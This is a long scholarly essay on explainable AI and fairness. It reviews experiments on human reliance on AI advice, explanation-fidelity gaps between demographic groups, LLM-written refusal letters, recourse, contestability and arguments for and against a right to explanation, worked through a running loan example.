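In many organisations, a person makes the final decision with a model's advice. An explanation is meant to help this person spot bad advice and overrule it. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) tested this in an experiment with 600 lay people, who read 14 short biographies and judged whether each one described a professor or a teacher.

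An AI recommended an answer for every biography. One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw the words that had mattered most, highlighted by LIME. These words were related to the job for one group, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and to gender for the other, such as "husband" and "wife". The highlights came from two real models with different vocabularies, but the researchers chose biographies on which the models agreed, so all three groups saw the same recommendations.

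Eight of the 14 recommendations were right. The six wrong ones followed stereotypes, labelling three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. A participant who had learned to recognise mistakes would have overruled these six and accepted the rest.

Neither kind of highlighting helped people do this, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The highlights did change when people overruled the AI. Participants who saw gendered words highlighted considered the AI less fair and more often went against stereotypes, for example by deciding that a woman was a professor, while those who saw job-related words tended to reinforce the stereotypes. The gendered-words group overruled the AI 4.5 percentage points more often, according to Gallaga in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, but their corrections were no more accurate.

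This affected fairness, which the researchers measured as the differences between men's and women's error rates. Gendered highlights reduced these differences, and job-related highlights increased them. The differences can shrink without any gain in accuracy. For example, a participant might accept all the advice except in two cases, where they correctly change one woman from teacher to professor and wrongly make the same change for another.

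| | AI's advice | After the two changes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Errors about women professors | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Errors about men professors | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Errors about women teachers | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Errors about men teachers | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The difference between women's and men's error rates falls from 75 to 50 percentage points for professors and from 75 to about 42 for teachers. The decisions are fairer by this measure, but the participant has only moved an error from one woman to another. There may be good reasons to want errors to fall more evenly, but this isn't the careful correction people usually expect when they put a human in charge. The result also depends on the AI's errors following stereotypes. If the AI had wrongly promoted women, the same suspicion would probably have made the differences larger.

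In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, both kinds of bar chart led participants to follow the biased model more closely. Predictions that women would repay on time fell by 13 percentage points when the chart showed gender and by 7 when it showed university, while predictions for men did not change significantly. Participants who saw gender in the chart were better at recognising that the model was unfair, yet their decisions about women became harsher. After learning about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

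The charts also raised accuracy by about 4 and 2 percentage points, but this is weak evidence in their favour. The researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, and their estimate of the right answer took this into account. People who followed the model's bias were therefore counted as right more often.

Telling participants about the bias helped those who had charts showing the university. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's, where 1 means equal rates, rose by 0.10 after participants learned that the model favoured men. It rose by 0.16 among those who also learned which colleges were women's colleges. No comparison group judged a second set of applicants without a disclosure, so practice could account for some of the change. More importantly, people with both charts and disclosures did not decide significantly more fairly than people with neither, so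 the disclosures mostly seem to have undone the harm from the charts.

Seeing that a model uses gender made people's decisions about professors and teachers less biased, but made their decisions about loans more biased. The two experiments used different tasks and measures of fairness, so it is hard to say why their results differ. A bar showing that gender counts against a borrower may look like evidence about risk, whereas the highlighted word "husband" is plainly a bad reason to call someone a teacher. A third experiment, by Wang, Liang and Yin (2023), supports the more pessimistic result. Goyal and colleagues report that explanations in that study made people's decisions less fair even after the researchers removed the model's predictions and explanations.

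### Showing people the bias as they decide

Explaining a bias might help people correct it, even if ordinary explanations don't. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 people in the United States, who decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates.

The researchers took the candidates' criminal histories from real records but assigned each history to Black and white candidates of both sexes, so race and sex did not predict who would reoffend. Every participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI's advice, and some with advice plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the overall bias and how much each input contributed to it. The researchers simulated the AI, deliberately making half of its advice wrong and generating the biases in the charts at random.

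For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between male and female candidates, and between Black and white candidates. These gaps shrank considerably from one condition to the next, and the researchers concluded that the charts made decisions significantly fairer than unassisted ones. However, participants judged 8 candidates alone, 16 with advice, and 32 with advice and the chart, and absolute gaps shrink as the number of cases grows even if nobody becomes fairer.

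A participant with no bias might be right 60 percent of the time about both men and women. Working alone, they judge four men and four women. If by chance they are right about three of the men and two of the women, this counts as a gap of 25 percentage points. With 16 men and 16 women, one extra correct answer produces a gap of only about 6 points. Chance gaps in favour of men and in favour of women don't cancel out across participants, because an absolute gap is never negative.

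The average gap that chance produces is approximately

√(2/π) × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / m)

where m is the number of candidates in each group. The second square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two accuracy rates. The first, about 0.80, converts it into an average absolute difference, assuming a bell curve. With 4, 8 and 16 candidates per group, the result is about 28, 20 and 14 percentage points. An exact calculation, which doesn't assume a bell curve, gives the slightly lower figures in the table.

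| | Alone | With advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates judged | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy (%) | 60.2 | 59.4 | 59.8 |
| Reported gap, men and women | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Reported gap, Black and white | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | 26.7 | 19.2 | 13.7 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Chance alone should reduce the gap by 13 points between the first condition and the last, and the reported reductions are 13.5 points for sex and 15.5 for race. None of the reported gaps is larger than an unbiased group of participants would produce by luck. Some participants may still have been biased, since 48 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, but these averages are not evidence of a bias that the charts could have reduced. The paper's other measures of fairness have the same problem, and some are even noisier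 because they use only the candidates who later reoffended, or only those who didn't.

Daish and colleagues considered whether the unequal numbers of cases could distort their results. They report that a simulation with synthetic data, run before the study, found no significant problem. This is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. A simulation of average accuracy would miss the problem, because chance inflates absolute gaps but doesn't push an average in either direction as the number of cases changes. The researchers also varied the order of the conditions, but this doesn't help because the chart always came with 32 cases.

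The paper also reports that the charts made decisions to deny parole more accurate. The average share of denials that were correct rose from 45 percent when participants decided alone to 53 percent with advice and 63 percent with the chart. The 45 percent figure is odd because half of the candidates were reoffenders, so if participants were right about 60 percent of all candidates, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The low average probably reflects how the analysis treated people who denied parole to very few candidates or none, which is more common among people who judge only eight cases. If so, this improvement could also result from the number of cases each participant judged.

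The study therefore can't establish whether showing people a model's bias makes their decisions fairer. The researchers could learn more from their existing data by drawing a balanced set of eight decisions from each participant in every condition and recalculating the gaps. A new study could use the same number of cases throughout.

The results that don't depend on absolute gaps are more modest. Overall accuracy stayed the same, and participants agreed with the AI about as often with the chart as without it. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. They also rated the system significantly harder to use with the chart than with advice alone or no advice.

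## Explanations and advice that serve some groups worse than others

Explanation fairness means that explanations are as accurate, stable and usable for one group as for another. A lender can approve women and men at the same rate and still explain its decisions better to one group. Suppose it refuses 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men. Every man's letter names the factor that lowered his score the most, but a third of the women's letters name the wrong one. Those ten women may spend a year fixing something that made little difference.

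Unequal explanations can also lead to unequal decisions. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, give the example of a diagnostic model that relies on irrelevant details such as the hospital's name. Doctors who see this in the explanations for male patients will distrust the model and use their own judgement. But if the explanations for female patients wrongly cite fever and heart rate, the same doctors will follow its bad advice. The women then get worse diagnoses, although the model is equally bad for both sexes.

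### A formal condition and five axioms

Popoola and Sheppard define explanation fairness with the condition

P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) ∈ S | X_rel = x, A = b)

for every set of explanations S, every x and every pair of groups a and b. E(X) is the explanation that someone with data X receives, and A is the protected attribute. X_rel stands for the task-relevant features, which means everything except the protected attribute and its proxies. In words: among people who are alike in all task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations must not depend on the protected attribute.

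The result depends heavily on which features count as relevant. If time at an address is relevant to lending, Ana's lender passes automatically, because two people with the same three figures always get the same explanation. If it is a proxy for sex, the test compares women and men with the same income and debts. The women have moved more recently on average, so more of their letters give time at the address as the reason, and the lender fails. The letters are the same in both cases, and the formula doesn't determine whether time at an address is a legitimate consideration.

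The condition doesn't test accuracy either. A lender that told everyone "You did not meet our criteria" would pass, while one that honestly explained that its model penalised women more heavily for debt would fail. In Popoola and Sheppard's own example, two applicants who differ only in their group both get a loan, but the model counts debt more heavily against one of them. The fault there is in the model, and a good explanation should reveal it. Dai and colleagues distinguish whether an explanation accurately portrays the model's fairness from whether the explanation method works equally well for every group.

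Popoola and Sheppard also propose five axioms, which they regard as minimal requirements for high-stakes systems.

| Axiom | What it requires | Ana's lender |
|---|---|---|
| Process consistency | Similar people in different groups get similar explanations | Passes, because letters depend only on the three figures |
| Counterfactual stability | Changing only someone's protected attribute barely changes the explanation | Passes, because the formula ignores sex |
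| Distributional parity | The overall distribution of explanations is about the same in each group | Fails, because the address averages −4 points for women and +4 for men |
| Actionability symmetry | Acting on the explanation costs each group the same on average | Depends on how one measures cost |
| Epistemic accessibility | People in each group are equally able to understand, contest and act on the explanation | Unknown until somebody asks them |

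Distributional parity is too strong to be a minimal requirement. The attributions of −4 and +4 are correct, and they are the best evidence that the address rule works against women. The lender could satisfy the axiom by changing the rule, which might be a good idea, or by making the explanations less accurate. A standard that requires equal explanations must therefore also require fidelity.

### Averages that hide a gap

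Developers usually report fidelity as one average, which can conceal a large difference between groups. Suppose a lender's explanations match its model for 95 percent of the 800 applicants in one group and 80 percent of the 200 in another. That makes 920 matches in 1,000, so the lender can truthfully report 92 percent fidelity. But applicants in the smaller group are four times as likely to get an explanation that doesn't match the model.

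Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measure such gaps in two ways. The first is how far the worst-served group falls below the average, which is 92 − 80 = 12 percentage points here. The second is the average difference between pairs of groups, which is 95 − 80 = 15 points here because there are only two groups.

Researchers trained neural networks and simpler models on four datasets, covering income, law students' bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They then tested how well explanation methods reproduced the models' predictions for people of different sexes or races. Their summary reports gaps between groups of up to 7 percent, but some of the detailed results are much larger. The accuracy of one method, LIME, in reproducing a neural network's income predictions differed by 20.6 percentage points between women and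 men. For the bar exam, its accuracy for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the average. The gaps were at most 2.4 points when LIME explained simple additive models. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

SHAP showed no gap when it used every input, because its attributions always add up to the model's output and so reproduce the prediction for everyone. Gaps appeared once the researchers limited the number of inputs in an explanation. Limited explanations are more realistic, since people don't want a refusal letter that lists a hundred reasons.

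Leaving an input out of an explanation can also hide discrimination. Suppose Ana's lender drops the address from its explanations and assumes the average of 12 points for everyone. The average woman's score then appears to be 40 − 6 + 12 = 46 points instead of 42, and the average man's appears to be 46 instead of 50. The 8-point gap between women and men disappears, but a simple comparison of fidelity could miss this because the errors are the same size and differ only in direction. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, an explanation misstates the difference between two groups' approval rates by exactly the difference between their average errors, counting overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. An auditor therefore needs to know the direction of the errors as well as their size.

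Dai and colleagues measure four qualities of an explanation and compare each across groups. To measure fidelity, they slightly alter the inputs that the explanation treats as unimportant. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has missed something. To measure stability, they make small random changes to a person's data and see how much the explanation changes. Consistency is whether repeated runs on the same data produce similar explanations, and sparsity is how few inputs the explanation uses.

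A study of six explanation methods on three datasets found that gaps between groups were more likely when the model was complex, and were most prominent in fidelity and sparsity. SHAP was among the methods most prone to these gaps, despite its perfect score in another study, so a good result on one measure is weak evidence about the others.

The choice of explanation method can also affect whether a difference between groups appears. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose a measure of whether explanations are less stable for one group than for another. Their survey reports that, in data on reoffending, SHAP alone showed no significant difference (p = 0.96), while an average of SHAP and LIME showed a significant one (p = 0.002).

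Comparing groups on one attribute at a time can also hide gaps. If four groups are the same size, and explanations are right for 85 percent of Black women, 95 percent of white women, 95 percent of Black men and 85 percent of white men, then they are right for 90 percent of women, men, Black applicants and white applicants. An auditor who checked sex and race separately would therefore find no gap.

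### Where the gaps come from

A shortage of data from small groups can't fully explain the gaps between groups, because Balagopalan and colleagues still found gaps after training models on equal numbers of people from each group. In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used simulated data to vary the possible causes separately, and found three conditions that widened the gaps in LIME's explanations.

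Gaps in explanation quality between groups widened when the training set left out part of a group, as if the lender's records included only women who had lived in one place for a long time. They also widened when an input meant different things for different groups. Time at an address might predict repayment well for men and poorly for women. A third condition was the absence of an input that affected the outcome, such as an applicant's savings. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models, and the researchers found similar results for the last two conditions in real income data. All three problems arise before anyone computes an explanation, so a lender that replaces LIME with another method may not get rid of them.

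The explanation method can itself add a gap between groups. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods on five language models, mostly using pairs of sentences that differed only in words such as "he" and "she". All six methods could produce explanations that differed significantly by gender in faithfulness, robustness and complexity, even in models trained only on a balanced set of sentences. Some of the tasks were artificial, such as identifying the gender in a sentence, so the study is better evidence that gaps can arise without biased data than of how large they would be at a lender.

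Researchers also compare groups by plausibility. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) does this with 20,148 social media posts used to study hate speech. Equal plausibility would make explanations equally convincing for every group, which could be harmful if the explanations were less accurate for some groups.

### When a language model writes the letter

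Attributions are hard for most applicants to read, so organisations have begun to use language models to put them into ordinary prose. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested whether the resulting explanations serve groups equally. They took 100 unfavourable decisions from each of four datasets, on credit, promotions, remedial classes and law school admissions. They gave five language models each person's data and the three most important SHAP values, and had each model write an explanation. They did this with protected attributes shown, hidden and swapped.

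In the credit data, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly named the most important factor for 90 percent of men but only 65 percent of women. It tended to put the applicant's checking account first, regardless of the SHAP values. The account was the top factor for 57 percent of the men and 38 percent of the women, so this tendency produced more errors for women.

In the promotion data, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour. GPT-4o mini presented it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases, presumably because more experience usually sounds better. About half of the women had one to five years' experience, compared with a quarter of the men. Hiding people's sex did not remove such gaps between women and men, because the errors came from other details. It could even make explanations less accurate. The model stated women's details correctly 96 percent of the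 time when protected attributes were shown and 84 percent when they were hidden.

The two most faithful models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, had no such gaps in faithfulness. But faithful models can still give some people less information. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included a disclaimer that race and gender had played no part in 38 percent of its explanations for non-white applicants and 12 percent of those for white applicants. The disclaimers took up part of the 250-word limit on each explanation. Explanations for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 percent of the less important factors when the model knew their race, and 28 percent when it did not.

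A lender that uses a language model in this way needs to test the finished letters as well as the attributions behind them. A suitable requirement would be that at least 98 percent of letters in each group name the factor with the largest attribution as the main reason. Setting a minimum for every group is better than requiring equality, which a lender could achieve by writing equally bad letters to everyone.

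A similar study provides much weaker evidence. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked five language models to explain the same decision about two people whose names or descriptions suggested different groups. Across up to 400 pairs, the explanations differed significantly on all eight measures, including length and tone. However, the test only checked whether the absolute size of the difference was above zero, so ordinary variation in wording would produce a significant result, much as chance inflated the gaps in the parole experiment by Daish and colleagues. A better test would also compare pairs of names from the same group, to see whether explanations differ more between groups than within them.

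### What an auditor can and cannot establish

Finding a gap in explanation quality between groups is easier than proving that there is none. Popoola and Sheppard argue that post-hoc methods with access only to a model's inputs and outputs can never certify explanation fairness. LIME and SHAP query the model on many made-up cases, some of which look unlike any real applicant. A dishonest lender could write a program that detects these cases and scores them with a fair formula, and real applicants with an unfair one. The explanations would then match those of an honest lender. Slack and colleagues (2020) built such a system and got misleading explanations from both methods.

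A certificate of fairness therefore can't rest on explanations alone. By Popoola and Sheppard's own argument, the hidden formula could be as unfair as the lender likes, so a passed audit doesn't set a lower bound on fairness, although they describe it as one. But the trick only works if the program can tell the auditor's cases from real ones, so an auditor who examines the lender's decisions about real applicants would see the effects of the unfair formula.

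Even if the lender is honest, an auditor can't observe whether Ana's sex affected her explanation, because nobody can see the letter she would have received as a man. Changing the sex on her file wouldn't change the letter, because the formula doesn't use sex. But women may move more often because they follow their partners' jobs. If Ana had been a man and had therefore lived at her address for six years, her score would have been 36 − 8 + 12 = 40, and the lender would have approved her. The lender's records show who moved but not why, so the auditor has to make an assumption about the causes to decide which comparison is right.

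Popoola and Sheppard conclude that certifying explanation fairness from observational data requires causal assumptions. This is true for individuals like Ana, but their formal condition requires less. It compares real women with real men who have the same relevant data, and an auditor can estimate the difference from records if both groups include enough such people. The causal assumptions are needed earlier, when somebody decides which inputs are proxies.

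Popoola and Sheppard recommend that an auditor first compare approval rates and error rates across groups, and then the explanations given to similar people in different groups. Next, the auditor changes the protected attribute to see whether the explanation changes, and compares how much effort each group would need to follow the advice. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend repeating these tests on later data and asking people from the affected groups whether they understand their explanations. A failed test is useful evidence of a problem, but passing doesn't rule one out. The auditor can also ask for the model itself. The address term is easy to see in Ana's formula, though the auditor would have to check that the lender uses the formula it published.

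### Equal explanations, unequal use

The same accurate letter can be much more useful to one person than to another. Popoola and Sheppard use the term epistemic fairness for an equal ability to understand an explanation and act on it. They cite work by Lünich and Keller (2024) in which people's understanding of complex explanations depended strongly on their education. Wording can also matter. "Your credit score is insufficient" and "50 more points would change this decision" may describe the same refusal, but only the second tells the applicant how much the score would have to rise.

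Trust is harder to judge because, as Popoola and Sheppard point out, people who have experienced discrimination by automated systems may reasonably distrust an accurate explanation. Equal trust would therefore be a poor aim, particularly if some groups have better reasons for suspicion. It would be more useful for a lender to test whether people in each group accept correct letters and question incorrect ones, which it could do by planting errors in some of the letters it shows volunteers.

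Epistemic injustice is a broader philosophical concept that covers wrongs people suffer as knowers. In Miranda Fricker's account, it includes giving someone less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice, which might happen to an applicant whom nobody believes when she says the address rule is unfair. It also includes leaving people without the concepts they need to make sense of their own experience, which might happen to an applicant who has never heard of a proxy and so can't say what is wrong with the rule.

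Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026), in *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, try to put numbers on these wrongs. They define a deficit as

Δ = |I* − I|

where I* is the ideal level of something such as credibility or understanding, and I is the actual level. They then use indices from economics to measure how unevenly people share these goods.

The choice of index affects whether an audit detects a gap between groups. Suppose two lenders each send refusal letters to 100 women and 100 men, and 120 of each lender's 200 readers can identify the main reason for their refusal. At the first lender these are 60 women and 60 men, and at the second they are 30 women and 90 men. The Gini index, which measures how concentrated a good is, is 0.4 for both lenders. The dissimilarity index, which measures how differently two groups are distributed, is 0 for the first and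 0.6 for the second. An auditor who looked only at the Gini index would miss that most women at the second lender could not identify the main reason for their refusal.

Quaresmini and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulation of a social platform with 100 users in two groups. Amplifying randomly chosen users made attention more unequal overall than amplifying one group did, but amplifying one group separated the groups more. They haven't tested the approach on explanations. They also acknowledge that it depends on finding a good proxy for each epistemic good, and that a deficit doesn't capture everything that makes an injustice wrong. For example, a lender might learn from a comprehension quiz who understood the letter, but not whether anyone would listen to their objections.

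### Why recourse matters, and how to compare it

For many people, the most useful part of a refusal letter is the advice on how to succeed next time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) argue that such recourse matters morally because people make plans that extend over years. Someone who can do nothing about a refusal loses some control over their life. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also argue that recourse should be robust, meaning that people could still reverse a bad decision if their circumstances were somewhat different.

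Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) argue that recourse is about making good recommendations, not explaining a decision. They judge recommendations by the capability approach, an ethical theory that focuses on what people are really able to do and be. On this view, even true advice is of very little use to someone who has no real opportunity to follow it.

The simplest way to compare groups is by how far the people refused in each group are from approval. Ana, for example, is 8 points away. Gupta and colleagues (2019) proposed training models so that the average distance is the same for each group. Popoola and Sheppard report that this training reduced accuracy only slightly.

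Equal distance has a serious flaw as a measure of fairness, because it leaves out everyone the lender approves. Suppose three refused women are 4, 8 and 12 points short, an average of 8, while the refused men are 6 points short on average. The lender then changes its formula so that two women it used to approve miss the threshold by 3 points each. The women's average falls to 30 ÷ 5 = 6 and matches the men's, but only because the lender has refused more women.

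Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) consider the actions people would have to take, including their side effects. A raise of 8 from her current employer would be enough for Ana, but a job that required her to move would have to pay 12 more to make up for the lost address points. Where women more often have to move to earn more, the same advice is harder for them to follow. Popoola and Sheppard describe the results as showing that a model's decisions can be fair with respect to group membership and still be harder for some groups to reverse.

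### Ben's savings

Ben applies to the same lender with the same figures as Ana: an income of 36, debts of 4 and two years at his address. He also scores 32, and his letter gives him the same three options. But Ben has 10 in savings, which the lender never asked about. He clears his debts that afternoon, which raises his score to 36 − 0 + 4 = 40, and the lender approves him.

Ana has no savings and can put aside 100 euros a month, so clearing her debts would take 40 months. If the lender counts part-years, she could reach the 8 points she needs in 22 months by combining two of the changes. She would have paid off 2,200 euros, worth 4.4 points, and gained almost 3.7 points for the extra time at her address. Her letter doesn't mention this option.

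Most of the formal measures do not distinguish Ana from Ben. The two applicants have the same data and the same explanation, so Popoola and Sheppard's condition holds, and they are equally far from the threshold. The axiom on cost doesn't help if the lender estimates the cost from its own data, which are identical for both. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) aims for fairness between individuals as well as groups, but these two letters would satisfy a rule that similar applicants should get similar advice.

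The philosophical accounts do distinguish Ben from Ana. Ben can actually clear his debts and Ana can't, which is the difference that matters in the capability approach. Even Ben's recourse is not very robust, since he would be in Ana's position if he had spent his savings on a car.

This difference can also create a gap between groups. Suppose everyone the lender refuses has Ana's figures, but 60 percent of the men and only 20 percent of the women have savings like Ben's. If people with those savings have no wait and the others each need 22 months, the average wait is 0.4 × 22 = 8.8 months for men and 0.8 × 22 = 17.6 months for women, even though the gap measured by distance is zero.

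The lender might object that it isn't responsible for who has savings, and that Ben's savings probably make him a safer borrower. This is a reasonable defence of lending to Ben before Ana, but not of how the lender reached that decision. Paying off the debt left Ben no richer, because he had savings of 10 and debts of 4 before, and savings of 6 afterwards. If his savings are a good reason to lend to him, the lender could have asked about them and approved him at once. It would then have had to think about what advice would help someone without savings.

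Requiring strictly equal costs also has problems. The lender could close the gap without helping Ana by making Ben wait 22 months before it recognises his repayment. It could also lower the threshold for applicants without savings, but some of them might then take loans they can't repay. Von Kügelgen and colleagues raise the possibility that society should address some of these inequalities directly instead of constraining the model. Free debt advice or better pay might help Ana more than any change to the formula.

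These are good reasons not to require equal costs, but the lender can still do better than send everyone the same letter. An online calculator would let Ana try combinations of changes and find the 22-month route without telling the lender anything about her finances. The lender could also record how many refused applicants later reapply and get a loan. If 30 percent of the men but only 10 percent of the women succeed within two years, the lender should find out why, even if every letter it sent was correct.

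## Accountability and the ability to challenge a decision

Suppose Ana paid off her debts before she applied, but the lender's record is out of date. Her recorded debt of 4 should be 0, so her true score is 36 − 0 + 4 = 40, which is enough for the loan. She needs the lender to find its mistake and reverse the refusal, not advice on how to do better next time.

A decision-maker is accountable when it must answer to someone who can judge the answer and impose consequences. Ana's lender is accountable only if somebody, such as Ana or an ombudsman, can demand its reasons, compare them with a standard and make it change its decision if they fall short. Transparency requires much less, so a lender that prints its formula on its website and ignores every complaint is transparent but not accountable. Responsibility is about whose action or job led to the outcome. The clerk who forgot to update Ana's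 record may be responsible for the refusal, but the lender has to answer for it.

Explanation methods supply only part of what accountability needs. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) points out that they show which inputs influenced a prediction, but not whether the reasoning is defensible by any explicit standard. The attribution of −8 for Ana's address doesn't tell her whether the lender should count addresses at all. Leonelli also argues that post-hoc explanations have no formal relationship to the model, so people who dispute one are disputing an approximation. The claim of no formal relationship goes too far, since SHAP's attributions add up to the model's output. But the lack of a standard would still be a problem with Ana's formula, where the attributions are exact.

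### What an explanation is for

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish three purposes that an explanation can serve.

| Purpose | Question for Ana's lender | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Should the lender use this formula at all? | The lender, with experts who check the formula |
| Recourse | How could Ana get a loan in future? | The lender gives advice and Ana acts on it |
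| Contestability | Was this refusal wrong? | Ana |

Justification concerns the use of a model for everyone, so the evidence for it includes the model's overall track record and the rules it follows. Few applicants can assess this evidence themselves, so most have to rely on experts, much as the public relies on scientists. Recourse and contestability concern a decision about one person. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, so the applicant and the lender can cooperate. Contestability is adversarial because the applicant suspects a mistake that the lender might prefer not to find.

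An explanation that helps someone get a different decision can be useless for challenging the original one. "Earn 8 more" is recourse advice, and it gives Ana no reason to think the refusal was wrong. To challenge discrimination, an applicant may need to know whether a different ethnicity or age would have changed the decision. A method that looks only for changes people can make will leave out ethnicity and age.

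Huang and Grote call a decision contestable if the person it affects receives enough information to support a demand to revoke it. They count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation. They adopt a triggering standard, under which the information only has to show a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. They distinguish this from an overturn standard, under which the information has to be enough to reverse the decision. If Ana could show that her debts were 2 rather than 4, she would deserve a review, but her corrected score would be 36 − 4 + 4 = 36 and the refusal would stand.

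They also assume, for simplicity, that the system decides alone. If a loan officer has the final say, Ana would need to know how the officer used the score as well as how the formula produced it.

### The argument for a right to an explanation

If Ana has a right to an explanation, the lender owes her one even when it would rather keep quiet. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, makes an influential case for such a right. On this account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. It has to protect something important, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject. The argument therefore needs four premises:

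1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, to follow the rules in pursuit of their goals, and to correct mistakes and unfairness.
2. Opacity threatens this interest in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than other measures would.
4. Institutions can provide explanations at a tolerable cost.

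Vredenburgh illustrates the interest with Kafka's *The Trial*, whose protagonist never learns what crime he is accused of, so he can't obey the rules or show that he is innocent. Being able to correct mistakes also matters for planning. Ana has little reason to spend years building a good credit history if a clerical error could cancel it and she couldn't get it corrected.

Vredenburgh thinks the lender should give Ana two kinds of explanation. For accountability, it should state the relevant rule and the main reasons for it, such as "We count years at an address because people who have moved recently miss more payments." Ana could dispute that reason. To help her plan, the lender should state what generally causes people to meet the rule. Both explanations differ from the usual output of XAI because neither requires a detailed account of how the formula processed her application.

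Zerilli and colleagues (2019) raise a difficulty for the second premise by arguing that human decisions can be just as inscrutable, because people are biased and invent respectable reasons afterwards. Critics who demand explanations only from algorithms therefore apply a double standard. Vredenburgh can accept most of this, because the premise covers any powerful institution, including those without computers, such as the court in *The Trial*. A bank manager who refuses loans on a hunch would also violate the right. This answers the charge of a double standard, but it makes the right much broader and therefore more burdensome to uphold.

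### Whether something else would work better

The third premise is the most open to objection, because there are several alternatives to explanations. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes philosophers who think an opaque system is acceptable if it is reliable enough. For example, a patient may be better off with an accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain than with an explainable but less accurate one.

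In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2024) recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is reason enough to object to it, however it reaches its decisions. Taylor also doubts that the explanations people want are available. In a complex model, it may be impossible to tell which factors made the difference to a decision. People also often want to know why a factor counts, but a machine has no reasons for counting it. A lender might count long-term loan history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth, and an applicant would judge these two reasons very differently.

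Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that the most plausible versions of a right to an explanation are superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to get what people want from them. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to discover that a decision was unjustified, but consider such cases too rare to support a right.

The objection about reasons is the easiest to answer. A formula has no reasons for counting Ana's address, but somebody at the lender chose to count it and can say why. Taylor accepts that a system may reflect its organisation's reasons, but replies that organisations often keep those reasons secret too. A right to an explanation would forbid this secrecy, so the secrecy is a weak argument against having that right.

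Judging outcomes also can't replace correcting individual mistakes. Suppose 2 percent of the lender's records contain a wrong debt figure, and the mistakes are equally common among women and men. Approval and repayment rates could look normal, and the lender could pass every test of its outcomes while wrongly refusing Ana. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

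A refused applicant can't know in advance whether hers is one of the rare cases. But the example of Ana's debt partly supports Karlan and Kugelberg, because a copy of her record would reveal the mistake more reliably than any explanation of the formula.

Vredenburgh considers a related objection, that evidence of wrongdoing is enough and is easier to provide. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skilled service jobs that used personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. Behm had evidence but never received an explanation. Vredenburgh replies that Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and that most people in Behm's position would not have realised that the test result was a reason to complain. They would first need to know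 why the employer considered the test relevant. This is probably true, but the case supports giving people expert help at least as strongly as giving them explanations.

Buijsman answers the argument from outcomes by pointing out that an accurate system doesn't guarantee accurate decisions, because people have to use it. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues (2023), participants tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 86 percent of the time, but participants were right 55.5 percent of the time alone and 53.9 percent with its help. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer in 72 percent of cases. Too much reliance also causes problems. Dell'Acqua (2022) found that recruiters using an 85 percent accurate system chose worse candidates than recruiters using a 75 percent accurate one, because they made less effort.

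These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would help. The neurosurgeons who saw heat maps of brain tumours did no better with them. Buijsman concludes more modestly that organisations may use opaque AI to support important decisions if people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. For instance, a loan officer could use an opaque model to find files that need a closer look, then decide each one on grounds the officer can state.

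### Cost and understanding

Taylor also attacks the fourth premise, arguing that to meet the demand for explanations, banks, hospitals and police forces would have to accept much closer scrutiny than bank managers and actuaries ever faced. Grote and Paulo (2025) add that laypeople lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret explanations of algorithms. Grote and Paulo would rather have independent institutions establish that models are safe.

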